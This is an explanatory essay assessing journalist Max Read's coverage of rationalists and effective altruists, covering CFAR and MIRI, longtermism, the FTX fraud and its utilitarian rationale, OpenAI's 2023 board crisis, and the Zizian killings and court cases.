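# Max Read on the rationalists and effective altruists of Silicon Valley

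## Max Read and the communities he writes about

Max Read is an American journalist who writes Read Max, a newsletter that explains the internet and the technology industry to outsiders. Between 2022 and 2025 he wrote at length about three news stories: the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX; the firing and return of the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and a series of killings linked to a small group that outsiders call the Zizians. All three involved people or ideas from two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists, and Read was writing for people who had mostly never heard of either. Rationalists try to reason better and to live by the results. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide where money and careers do the most good. Both communities helped to make the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence a serious subject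 in Silicon Valley.

Max Read came to these communities from writing about internet culture, and he treats the Rationalists as an online subculture. He worked at the news and gossip site Gawker from 2010 to 2015 and became its editor-in-chief, according to Brooklyn Magazine's *People in Your Neighborhood*. He quit in July 2015 over editorial freedom, according to Adweek's *RD Recap*, and in November began editing a temporary blog about life online for New York magazine. By the following spring he was editing Select All, the magazine's new technology site. He has also written for the New York Times and its magazine, and he lists an essay, "Going Postal", chosen for *Best American Essays*. On WNYC radio between 2016 and 2019, he discussed Facebook's power over voters, fake web traffic and conspiracy theories.

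The newsletter is a one-person business. In the last week of January 2025, Read told readers that it had about 50,000 subscribers and that the roughly 3,000 who paid allowed him to write it full-time. The total had passed 62,000 by early 2026. Read described the newsletter's mission in *What I'm reading to understand FTX* as "explaining the new weird future in a distinctly unprofessional manner". His essays on these communities contain little original reporting. He reads blog posts, forum threads, legal filings and other journalists' stories, links to them, quotes the telling parts and arranges them in a timeline with a cast list. He called the results "part syllabus, part explainer" in *Read everything about Twitter and FTX in one place*.

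Read writes in a comic voice. In *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*, he compared the culture of AI research to a cross between the doctrinal quarrels of the early Christians and the gossip of a high-school theater crew. In the same piece, he described his newsletter as the "idiosyncratic and highly biased" view of one man in New York. The bias shows in the background reading he recommends on Rationalism, all of it critical: an article by Ellen Huet in Bloomberg, one by Cade Metz in The New York Times, and "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres that places Rationalism and effective altruism in a single family of harmful ideologies.

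A writer who works this way repeats his sources' mistakes, and Read usually published within days of the events. But he tends to say when he doesn't know something. In the OpenAI guide he invents a line of dialogue for the chief executive, but only after saying he has no evidence that such a conversation took place. In the Zizian essay he repeats a belief attributed to the group by a website warning about it, then adds that he could not find it in the leader's own writing.

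### What Read means by Rationalism

Read capitalizes Rationalism to distinguish it from the Enlightenment philosophy and from the ordinary use of reason. He uses the word for a particular contemporary community, or as an umbrella term for many people and groups who share jobs, hobbies and institutions. Its main idea, he writes, is that people can and should develop their reasoning skills to get better results in their personal, political and economic lives. The notes to *The Cult of Rationalism in Silicon Valley* (2025), an Angry Planet podcast episode with Read as the guest, describe it as something "between a movement, a community, and a self-help program."

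In practice, he says, Rationalists invent and test mental tricks for thinking more clearly, which they call "debugging", by analogy with fixing faulty software. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that grew out of the community, runs workshops that teach techniques close to ordinary self-help or cognitive therapy. A participant begins by writing a "bugs list" of things in life that are going wrong. One remedy is a trigger-action plan, which ties a small action to a concrete cue, such as putting down the house keys. Another is the "inner simulator", in which the participant imagines that a plan has already failed and notices whether this comes as a surprise. If it doesn't, the plan needs work.

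The second, odder practice is to pursue abstract arguments and thought experiments with great care and then, Read writes, try to live by the conclusions, even when these look ridiculous from outside. His main example is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. A rationalist reasons that such an AI is coming and that it would be powerful enough to shape everything that happens afterward, so making sure it respects human morality matters more than anything else a person could work on. They conclude that they ought to spend their life doing that work.

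People have done this. Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, recalled in a December 2025 fundraising post that she took up the problem in 2008 because almost nobody else had. Perhaps twenty people were working on it, and their hours added up to about five full-time jobs. She remembered being scared about AI "all the time". Her case supports Read's picture of people who act on their conclusions, but it also suggests that he states the argument too strongly. His believer thinks that a "godlike" machine is "inevitably" on its way. Salamon's reason was that the problem was neglected, and that reason holds even if the machine isn't inevitable. A moderate chance of catastrophe would be enough, with hardly anyone working to prevent it.

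An older About page on LessWrong, the Rationalist community's main website, lists interests including "the study of human rationality, the general field of improving our decisions", technology, and the long-term future of humanity. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Gebru and Torres in a magazine close to effective altruism, defines Rationalism as a community that works out how people can make good decisions and come to true beliefs. Both self-descriptions closely match the first half of Read's definition, but neither includes the second half, about living by strange conclusions. That half is an outsider's observation about what members do, and Read's later argument depends mostly on it.

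### Yudkowsky and his institutions

The central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI whom Read calls the movement's godfather. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009. He also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction in which Harry applies Yudkowsky's principles of reasoning to the world of magic. Read notes that the story introduced many members to the movement. According to the history on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site, Yudkowsky had turned mainly to fiction by about 2013, and by 2015 activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its earlier level. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017, and it recovered.

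Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI (2016) described its work as basic research on smarter-than-human AI, intended to help others design systems "aligned with our interests". In this sense, "alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. MIRI has since put much of its effort into arguing that governments should be able to halt the most advanced AI development.

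Alignment is one part of AI safety, which EA Forum's *AI safety* defines as the study of ways to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. In the OpenAI guide Read complains, with some justice, about how much the term "AI safety" covers, including sensible questions about how governments might use these systems, worries about faked videos, and the fear that a future AI will torture copies of people who failed to help create it. He is equally critical of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. He found that OpenAI alone had set very different thresholds for AGI, describing it as a system "generally smarter than humans", as one that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, as the equal of a median human co-worker, and as "magic intelligence in the sky". In a footnote he declines to endorse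 the Rationalists' central fear, that a computer intelligence could threaten humanity's existence.

AI safety has also grown beyond the people who started it, and many who now work on it have never read Yudkowsky. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that safety research is growing in ordinary computer science departments, and that applications to one training program rose about twentyfold in three years.

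### Did CFAR avoid talk of AI?

Read's account of CFAR needs correcting. Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, and its main product has been a four-and-a-half-day retreat for about 25 guests. Read wrote that CFAR "avoids much A.I. talk" and concentrates on workshops for businesses and would-be Rationalists.

Some of what CFAR has published supports him. CFAR's *Mission* mentions AI once, between bioengineered weapons and climate change in a list of coming problems, and offers "rationality geeks" a place to trade notes on how their minds work. CFAR's early mission was "cause-neutral", according to *CFAR should explicitly focus on AI safety*, a discussion page written when that was changing. This meant that CFAR taught reasoning and let its guests decide what to use it for.

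The change came in December 2016, when Salamon announced that CFAR cared "a lot about AI Safety efforts in particular" and would aim its work at the small groups of people tackling existential risk, the risk that something destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. Graduate students and researchers in AI were first on her list of people to reach. CFAR would continue its public workshops, partly because it needed the revenue. Its formal mission, as listed on the *Center for Applied Rationality* page of Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, includes "searching for ideas on how to align machine intelligence".

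Salamon's December 2025 account goes further back and is much franker. From 2012 to 2020, she wrote, most of CFAR's donations came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. At the workshops she paid most attention to guests who might do good work on AI safety, donate, or help spread the culture. About 1,900 people attended a program of that length or longer. In *CFAR update and new CFAR workshops*, a LessWrong thread from September 2025, a person who had worked on a series of workshops for computer scientists recalled that these were openly recruitment programs for MIRI, and that most or all participants had a technical interview before they were invited.

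Read's sentence fairly describes an ordinary class, where a guest might have spent the morning on trigger-action plans and heard little about AI, but it is wrong about CFAR's purpose. Read also used the present tense for an organization that was barely operating. CFAR (2025) told supporters that it had gone "pretty quiet" after 2020 and stayed so until the middle of 2025. The sentence fits the revived CFAR better, since Salamon says that its workshops no longer exist to recruit for AI safety, and CFAR (2026) advertised one as a "mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists".

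The slip matters because it makes self-improvement and AI look like separate parts of the movement, when in CFAR's busiest years the self-improvement work was justified largely by its usefulness to work on AI. Read's own essay hints at this when it mentions a senior CFAR figure who judged one attendee by her likely effect on the AI cause.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Read has defined effective altruism twice. In his reading list on FTX, he called it a utilitarian philosophy of charity (Read 2022). Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone's well-being. He wrote that effective altruists at best bring rigor and evidence to the question of where to give, and at worst spend resources on "elaborate, bizarre fantasies about the future". By 2025 he was calling it a school of philanthropy that owes "a huge debt" to the Rationalists.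 Asterisk defines effective altruism as a community that uses reason and evidence to improve the world as much as possible, which is close to the favorable half of Read's first definition. The Asterisk definition leaves out utilitarianism, and many effective altruists would say that a person can want to give well without being a utilitarian about everything.

The unfavorable half is aimed at longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. The reasoning is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that their lives count as much as present ones. Then an action that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million saves, on average, a million lives, more than almost any charity can save. The same reasoning easily leads to funding work on AI. Its weak point is the one-in-a-million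 figure, because nobody can measure it, and a made-up probability multiplied by an enormous population can justify nearly anything. Whether Read's word "fantasies" is fair depends on how much evidence supports that figure for a given risk. He doesn't argue the point for AI and assumes his readers will find the idea far-fetched.

Max Read cites longtermism as evidence that Rationalism influenced effective altruism, which is only partly right. Yudkowsky's circle worried about extinction early on, but longtermism's name and the academic case for it came largely from Oxford philosophers such as William MacAskill, who were themselves founders of effective altruism.

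The communities do have real ties. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a large funder aligned with effective altruism, recommended $560,000 over two years for a CFAR summer program, and in 2020 it recommended $375,000 for CFAR's general support. Salamon wrote that a significant part of CFAR's workshop income came from effective altruists, who balked less at the $3,900 price because they saw it as an expense in a good cause. A critic writing in The New Atlantis concludes in *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* that the two movements are "virtually synonyms".

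That is too strong. Someone who gives a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets, because trials show that nets save lives cheaply, is an effective altruist and may never have opened LessWrong. Someone else may go to a CFAR workshop to stop procrastinating and have no views on charity. As Read points out, not all rationalists share the concern with AI. In reply to Salamon's 2016 announcement for CFAR, one guest who had enjoyed a workshop wrote that they were fully behind rationality as a project but "super skeptical" of much of what MIRI did. Many people belong to only one of these groups, so it helps to ask which one each person in Read's stories came from.

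He wrote about them on three main occasions:

- **November and December 2022:** a reading list on the collapse of FTX, whose founder was a prominent effective altruist. Read last updated it on December 1.
- **November 2023:** *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*, which Read published in the week the company's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back.
- **Late January 2025:** *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults*, in which Read set out the killings and asked why Rationalism keeps producing groups that look like cults.

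## Money and power: FTX in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023

### What happened at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the exchange FTX two years later. By 2022 FTX was the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, and Bankman-Fried, then worth about $20 billion on paper, said he would give away almost all of it. That November a leaked balance sheet showed how closely the two companies' finances depended on each other. Changpeng Zhao, who ran the larger exchange Binance, began selling off a big holding of FTT, a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX didn't have it because Bankman-Fried had moved billions of dollars of their deposits to Alameda.

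A New York jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and he is serving 25 years. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on June 12, 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). He has always maintained that FTX would have survived without the panic. The judges found that his claims about repaying customers in full didn't matter, as Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reports, and they upheld an $11 billion forfeiture order.

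### Read's reading list

Read's (2022) page on FTX is a set of links with short comments between them and little argument of its own. He stopped updating it before prosecutors had charged anyone. He wrote that it seemed Alameda had lost heavily on bad trades and FTX had secretly covered the losses with customers' deposits. The jury later accepted much the same story. He also repeated plenty of gossip about the executives' love lives and use of stimulants, usually including the denials, and was skeptical that drugs explained the risk-taking.

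The page explains how Bankman-Fried became "the respectable face of crypto". He was more willing than most of his industry to work with politicians and regulators. Journalists enjoyed his bluntness. On a Bloomberg podcast in April 2022, he more or less described one of crypto's main ways of making money as a Ponzi scheme. He was also known as an effective altruist and was a major donor to charity and the Democratic Party. Because he seemed to be in crypto only to pay for good causes, he looked safer than a true believer in Bitcoin.

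Effective altruists also gained from their association with Sam Bankman-Fried. Wiblin (2022), introducing him on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization within the movement, called him the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. The episode presented him as a model of an ambitious career. On November 17, the organization put a notice above the transcript saying it no longer endorsed that portrayal.

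Read's two-sided definition of effective altruism leaves open whether Bankman-Fried belonged with the rigor or with the "bizarre fantasies". In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him where he would give his next million dollars (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, 2022). He chose pandemic preparedness. He wanted to lobby Washington to spend more on it, through a group in which his brother was heavily involved, and to build up vaccine stockpiles and early detection. Two years into COVID, that was not a bizarre choice. If effective altruism led him astray, it did so more through how he thought about means and risk than through the causes he picked.

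On that, Read has a single clause. The fraud, "we might speculate", could have been justified on utilitarian grounds. He doesn't say how.

### How such a justification would run

A utilitarian who can't be sure how an act will turn out goes by its expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This gives people spending money on themselves no reason to gamble wildly, because a second million dollars improves a life less than the first. But if a donor can always find another useful project to fund, the second billion does about as much good as the first, so the donor should consider only the average outcome, not how widely the outcomes vary. Economists call this being risk-neutral.

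Bankman-Fried accepted each part of this argument. He agreed with Cowen that he was a fairly pure utilitarian, said he felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and thought that effective altruists could spend billions of dollars a year extremely well. Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears, and keep playing it, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried didn't turn it down, but he wanted to assume that humanity would not have settled the second Earth anyway, and he noted that nobody could really know that they were being offered such a bet. When Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead end in "an enormously valuable existence".

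Each round doubles the stake with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses all of it, so the average return is 1.02 times the stake. A risk-neutral player accepts the first round and, because the odds stay the same, every round after it.

| Rounds played | Expected value (stake = 1) | Chance of having anything left | Holdings of a player who survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% | 32 |
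| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 |

After ten rounds, about 999 players in every thousand have lost everything. The average holding is still above the original stake because the rare survivor has 1,024 times that amount. A gambler who wanted wealth to compound over time would instead use the Kelly criterion, which for this bet means staking 2 percent of one's money each round.

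It takes one more step to get from this reasoning to fraud. Alameda needs cash and can take customers' deposits. If its trades recover, it returns the money, nobody notices, and the profits go to charity. If they don't, the customers lose their savings. A strict utilitarian multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and compares the totals, giving no separate weight to the customers' lack of consent.

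The calculation supports taking the money only if the person doing it leaves a lot out. More than a million people lost money when FTX fell, and charities had to drop plans that depended on its grants. The person estimating the chance of recovery also needed the cash, so he was badly placed to judge the odds. Even the premise about donors looks doubtful here, because when one man supplies so much of a movement's funding, losing him probably does more harm than doubling his fortune does good.

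Critics disagree about which step to reject. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin asks whether to drop the assumption that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, or to give up formal decision rules altogether. Constantin doesn't want to abandon calculated risks or the use of probabilities. That seems right, since a person can use expected values every day and still refuse to bet the whole stake repeatedly.

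### Did the philosophy cause the fraud?

An answer to a podcast host's thought experiment is weak evidence about what went on in FTX's accounts, and the trial provided better evidence. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in that framework. She also remembered him saying he would flip a coin that might destroy the world if heads would make it more than twice as good.

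Morris, a journalist who covered the collapse for the crypto news site CoinDesk, makes the fullest case against the movement in the 2025 book *Stealing the Future*. Beck (2026) reviews the book for the legal site Lawfare in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves*. In Beck's summary, Morris argues that the main driver of the collapse was an "ends justify the means" hubris that Bankman-Fried learned from effective altruism. Beck thinks Morris's best evidence is Bankman-Fried's 20-minute speech at his sentencing, where he defended his conduct when remorse would have served him better. But Beck doesn't think Morris proves the point, because Bankman-Fried also had a gambler's temperament. Beck adds that Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos deceived its investors, told herself a similar story about saving the world without drawing on effective altruism.

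William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who brought Bankman-Fried into the movement, had answered the charge before the book appeared. Days after the collapse, in *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), he wrote that he used to think harmful misuse of effective altruist ideas was unlikely and that he "was probably wrong". In the longer *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), he rejects what he calls naive utilitarianism, the view that only promoting well-being matters. He argues that even a pure utilitarian has very strong reasons to act with integrity, because common moral rules contain a lot of wisdom and a clever argument for breaking them is probably mistaken. He adds that since nobody should be certain of utilitarianism, everyone should also respect ordinary prohibitions for their own sake. He attributes the fraud to hubris, incompetence and missing controls, and doubts that anyone committed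 it after calculating that it would do good.

MacAskill is an interested party because he advised FTX's charitable fund, which according to Beck gave $33 million in 2022 to groups connected with him. His argument about integrity is still a good one, but it is about what effective altruists ought to conclude from their principles, while Morris's charge is about what one of them did conclude. If Ellison's testimony is accurate, Bankman-Fried had heard the standard utilitarian defense of honesty and decided it didn't work.

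One reply to MacAskill on the effective altruists' forum argued statistically that members of a tiny movement had committed more than a tenth of the largest financial frauds in history. That figure depends on a single event, so it is weak evidence. The same writer pointed out, more convincingly, that most of the group around Bankman-Fried were effective altruists, some of whom had adopted his vision as their own. Colleagues who quit Alameda in 2018 had described him to MacAskill as reckless and always wanting to double down, so a philosophy of risk-neutrality would have suited him whether or not it shaped him.

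Bankman-Fried's later remarks don't settle what his motives were, because he changes his stated beliefs too readily to be a reliable witness. In messages to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, days after the bankruptcy, he agreed that his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, but then said that wasn't all of it. He later said that he had meant corporate image-making and that his charitable aims were real. From prison he has posted a thread on why he became a Republican, which Beck reads as part of a campaign for a pardon.

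The best-supported charge is the modest one that effective altruism and related ideologies "helped cloak" the fraud, as the publisher's description of Morris's book puts it. This matches Read's account of why people trusted Bankman-Fried. Ellison's testimony makes it plausible that the philosophy also gave him permission, but nobody has shown that he wouldn't have taken the deposits without it.

### The firing and return of Sam Altman

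MacAskill observed that FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. OpenAI's board had unusual powers, and on November 17, 2023, four of its six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Over the weekend Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. About 745 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted for the firing but signed the letter and apologized. By the following Wednesday Altman was back, and three of the four who had removed him were off the board.

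Read explained the episode through two tensions built into the company, one of them cultural. OpenAI's founders set out to build a superintelligent machine before anyone else because they feared what would happen if someone built a bad one. That gave the staff reason both to hurry and to be afraid, and Read thought Altman wanted to release products faster than the board liked.

The other tension was structural. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a limited profit, while the nonprofit's board kept legal control of the whole organization. Microsoft then invested $1 billion. Read compares OpenAI to ordinary charities, where the biggest donors end up setting the priorities regardless of the bylaws. OpenAI was supposed to build software without putting profit first, but its biggest donor was a software company that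 expected a return. He called the result "an extremely unstable nonprofit". In his account, the firing resulted from the cultural tension, and the structural tension then determined who won.

Read concludes more generally that investors had let "wide-ranging, often ridiculous" notions of existential risk spread through AI research, and had even encouraged them, while they cost nobody anything. Once language models looked likely to save on labor costs, those notions began to come "between investors and their payout", and the arrangement could not last.

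People online were sorting everyone into "doomers", who want AI slowed down, and "accelerationists", who want it built as fast as possible. Read thought this division was too neat. He also thought it somewhat unfair to equate the first camp with effective altruism and AI safety, or the second with "e/acc", an online movement for unrestrained technological growth. Many researchers fitted neither camp, and OpenAI as a company belonged to both. In the footnote where he declined to endorse the idea of existential risk, Read made clear that he was only describing how board members might have seen their duty.

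Read was right to be careful with the labels. The head of the crypto exchange Coinbase had blamed Altman's firing on an "EA, decel, AI safety coup". Of the four directors who voted Altman out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had ties to effective altruism. The firing also needed the votes of Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Read mentions no such ties for either of them.

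### What the board's reasons turned out to be

Read admitted that outsiders did not know what Altman had been less than candid about. The information that has come out since only partly fits the first tension Read described.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing for the new board. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found that the old directors had lost trust in Altman, that they had not fired him over concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm issued no written report, so outsiders can't check how it reached these conclusions. Two months later, in a longer account, Toner said that Altman had not told the board about the release of ChatGPT or his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives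 had described psychological abuse and supplied screenshots of him lying.

Sutskever's evidence supports the same conclusion. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that he and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages for the board, alleging "a consistent pattern" of lying by Altman, particularly about safety.

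Most of this describes a quarrel about honesty, so "safety against speed" is a poor summary. Safety was one of the subjects on which the directors believed Altman had misled them, and a board that exists to keep a technology safe has special reason to mind that. Read gave a better explanation later in his own essay. He suggested that a director might simply not trust Altman, and that distrust was reason enough when the job was to oversee something the directors thought so dangerous. He also looked up the research paper by Toner that Altman had complained about, found it "wildly complimentary" to OpenAI, and wondered whether Altman wanted her off the board.

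The structural half of Read's account has held up much better. Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. Thrive was about to lead a sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the firing put the sale at risk. Read had asked in a footnote how many people who signed the staff letter had their savings tied up in the company. OpenAI has since reorganized as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit still appoints its directors but owns 22.5 percent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft.

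Read's broader claim, that investors tolerated talk of existential risk only while it cost them nothing, explains Altman's return better than his firing. It also understates the earlier conflict at OpenAI. According to the New York Times account he quotes, a group of researchers tried to have Altman pushed out in 2021, well before ChatGPT. When they failed, they left and founded a rival company, Anthropic.

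### Read's forecast, three years on

Read wrote that the OpenAI story was not important and that a normal person had no particular reason to care about it. He argued that OpenAI had never made a profit and might never make one, and that it was one of many companies working on similar technology. He added that the technology's power to transform anything was "as-yet unrealized" and depended on untested assumptions.

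He was right about the profits. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It also still has close competitors. But the business is much larger than it was in 2023, when OpenAI expected revenue of about $1 billion for the year. By the end of November 2026 its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though that rate had barely moved in two months.

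His view of the technology has become outdated. The research organization METR measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), published in November, puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, most of them in software, and finds the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

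"As-yet unrealized" was a fair description in November 2023, but Read was wrong to conclude that people needn't care. Whoever could dismiss the head of OpenAI, or overrule the dismissal, had some control over a technology that might become very powerful, and that deserved readers' attention even if the odds were modest. Read's doubts about existential risk are a separate matter, because a skeptic can accept all of METR's figures on what the systems can do and still think that people will keep such systems under control.

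## The Zizians: Read's account and the record since

On January 20, 2025, hours after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car on a highway in northern Vermont. Maland and one of the two people in the car died in the gunfight that followed. The New York Post reported almost immediately that the stop involved a "migrant suspect", and right-wing accounts on social media called the killer an illegal immigrant.

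As Read told his subscribers the following week, the suspects turned out to be programmers. Teresa Youngblut, the driver, was an American computer-science student. Her dead companion, Ophelia Bauckholt, was a German who had worked for trading firms. Read insists that neither was a "migrant", which slightly oversimplifies the case of Bauckholt, a foreigner on a work visa, but both were in the country legally. A government database had wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired.

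Jessica Taylor, a blogger who knew Bauckholt, recognized her and wrote on Twitter that she had been "somewhat of a Ziz fan". Read cautioned that Rationalism doesn't necessarily lead anyone into violence.

### The events in Read's order

Ziz is the online name of Ziz LaSota, who earned a computer engineering degree in Alaska in 2013. In Read's account, she moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 to work on AI safety and became well known around MIRI and CFAR. A senior person at CFAR told her she would probably be "net negative" for the cause, meaning she would do more harm than good. By 2019 she had turned against both organizations and was repeating a former employee's unproven accusations against MIRI.

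That November, Ziz and three associates put on Guy Fawkes masks and blocked the entrance to a CFAR reunion. Police arrested all four. Their pamphlet attacked MIRI's claim to be making AI safe. If alignment means giving a machine its morality, they asked, who decides what that morality should be? The arrests made the group more hostile, and its members sued the county over their treatment. Rationalists set up a website to warn people about Ziz. Read doubts that the four would have called themselves Zizians.

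Ziz and another of the four, Gwen Danielson, then stopped appearing in court. Their lawyer reported that Ziz had apparently died in a boating accident and that Danielson was rumored to be dead too, but both were alive.

Several of Ziz's associates were living in vehicles on land in Vallejo, California, owned by 80-year-old Curtis Lind. Lind said they owed him rent, and he tried to evict them. In November 2022, days before the eviction, someone drove a sword through Lind, who survived. He shot two of the people there, killing Emma Borhanian, who had taken part in the CFAR protest.

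On New Year's Eve, someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko at their home in Pennsylvania. Their daughter, Michelle, was a friend of Ziz. Police investigating the killings arrested Ziz for obstruction and disorderly conduct, and she was out of custody by mid-2023.

Little more came out about the group for 18 months. On January 17, 2025, somebody stabbed Lind to death in Vallejo. The Vermont shootout followed three days later. Police arrested Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, for Lind's murder, and reporters found that he and Youngblut had applied for a marriage license. Investigators also believed that Michelle Zajko had bought the guns found in the car in Vermont. These personal links, more than any shared belief, persuaded the authorities that the cases were connected.

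### What Ziz believes

Read relies heavily on a 2021 summary of Ziz's ideas by Slimepriestess, a blogger he describes as semi-sympathetic. According to this summary, Ziz believes that every creature that might be capable of feeling is a person with the same rights as a human being, and that eating meat is therefore part of an enormous, continuing atrocity. Read remarks that radical veganism isn't especially strange among the utilitarians around LessWrong.

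Her theory of the mind is much odder. Ziz holds that the left and right hemispheres of the brain are two separate people, who can differ in sex and in moral character. She considers most people "nongood", meaning either evil or content to be the puppets of an evil society. She calls one person in 20 "single good", because one hemisphere sees all creatures the way most people see a child, and one in 400 "double good", because both hemispheres do.

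The second figure is the square of the first, as if each hemisphere independently had a one-in-20 chance of being good. But on that assumption, nearly one person in ten would have exactly one good hemisphere, about twice the number Ziz gives. Read quotes no evidence for either figure.

In 2018 Ziz and some friends acted on the theory by trying to put one half of the brain to sleep at a time, hoping to give each hemisphere its own awareness. One of them, Maia Pasek, reportedly died by suicide during this period.

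A person who accepts all this has a reason to ignore other people's moral objections, since most people are supposedly puppets. But that isn't a reason to attack a landlord. A rule of never surrendering, which the warning website attributes to the group, would best explain the violence. The reasoning is that giving in to a threat rewards it, and that people will learn not to threaten you if you always fight back, however much harm you suffer.

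This resembles timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010. It tells people to choose as if their choice also determined what anyone predicting their behavior will expect. The rule works only against an opponent who foresees the resistance and can walk away, and a police officer making an arrest usually can't walk away.

Read couldn't trace the rule to Ziz's own writing, and her conduct doesn't clearly support it either. Police in rural Maryland arrested her and her associates Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank on February 16, 2025. The three had tactical gear and ammunition on gun belts, but a state trooper testified that Ziz had told him they were willing to leave, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026). No one died in the encounter. In Lind's case, prosecutors allege that the motive was his upcoming testimony about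 the 2022 attack, which would explain the killing without any appeal to philosophy.

### Counting the dead

In his introduction, Read calls the Zizians a cult "implicated in at least six murders". Six people died violently, but two of them belonged to the group or its circle.

| Who died | When | What happened | Who faces a murder charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian | November 2022 | Lind shot her during the attack on him | Alexander Leatham and Suri Dao |
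| Richard Zajko | December 31, 2022 | Somebody shot him at home | Michelle Zajko |
| Rita Zajko | December 31, 2022 | Somebody shot her at home | Michelle Zajko |
| Curtis Lind | January 17, 2025 | Somebody stabbed him | Maximilian Snyder |
| David Maland | January 20, 2025 | He was shot in the Vermont gunfight | Teresa Youngblut |
| Ophelia Bauckholt | January 20, 2025 | Another agent shot her in the same gunfight | Nobody |

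Borhanian's death counts as a murder only because California law can hold attackers responsible when their victim kills one of them in self-defense. No one faces a murder charge over Bauckholt's death. That leaves four people whom members of the group may have murdered. Read's essay supports the lower number, since he later writes of "at least three other murders" besides the Vermont shooting. The six don't include Pasek or Jay Winterford, another associate who died by suicide.

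### The court cases

No court has yet convicted anyone over any of the six deaths. WHYY reported that by early 2026 seven people linked to the group were in jail in three states awaiting trial. The cases have moved slowly since.

Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland, and federal prosecutors want the death penalty. Officials say that Youngblut fired the bullet that killed Maland and that another agent then wounded her and killed Bauckholt, according to WHYY's *Member of cultlike Zizian group, a Delco native*. Her lawyers see reasons to doubt the "accuracy and forthrightness" of the officers' accounts, according to a defense filing quoted in Keays's *‘Substantial concerns’* (VTDigger, 2026). *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026) reports that her lawyer also complained that prosecutors had handed over little evidence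 in 18 months, and feared that officers might delete material from their personal phones.

A hearing on September 28, 2026 was the first in more than a year. The judge said she would now supervise the exchange of evidence and set another hearing for November 23, according to Keays's *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026).

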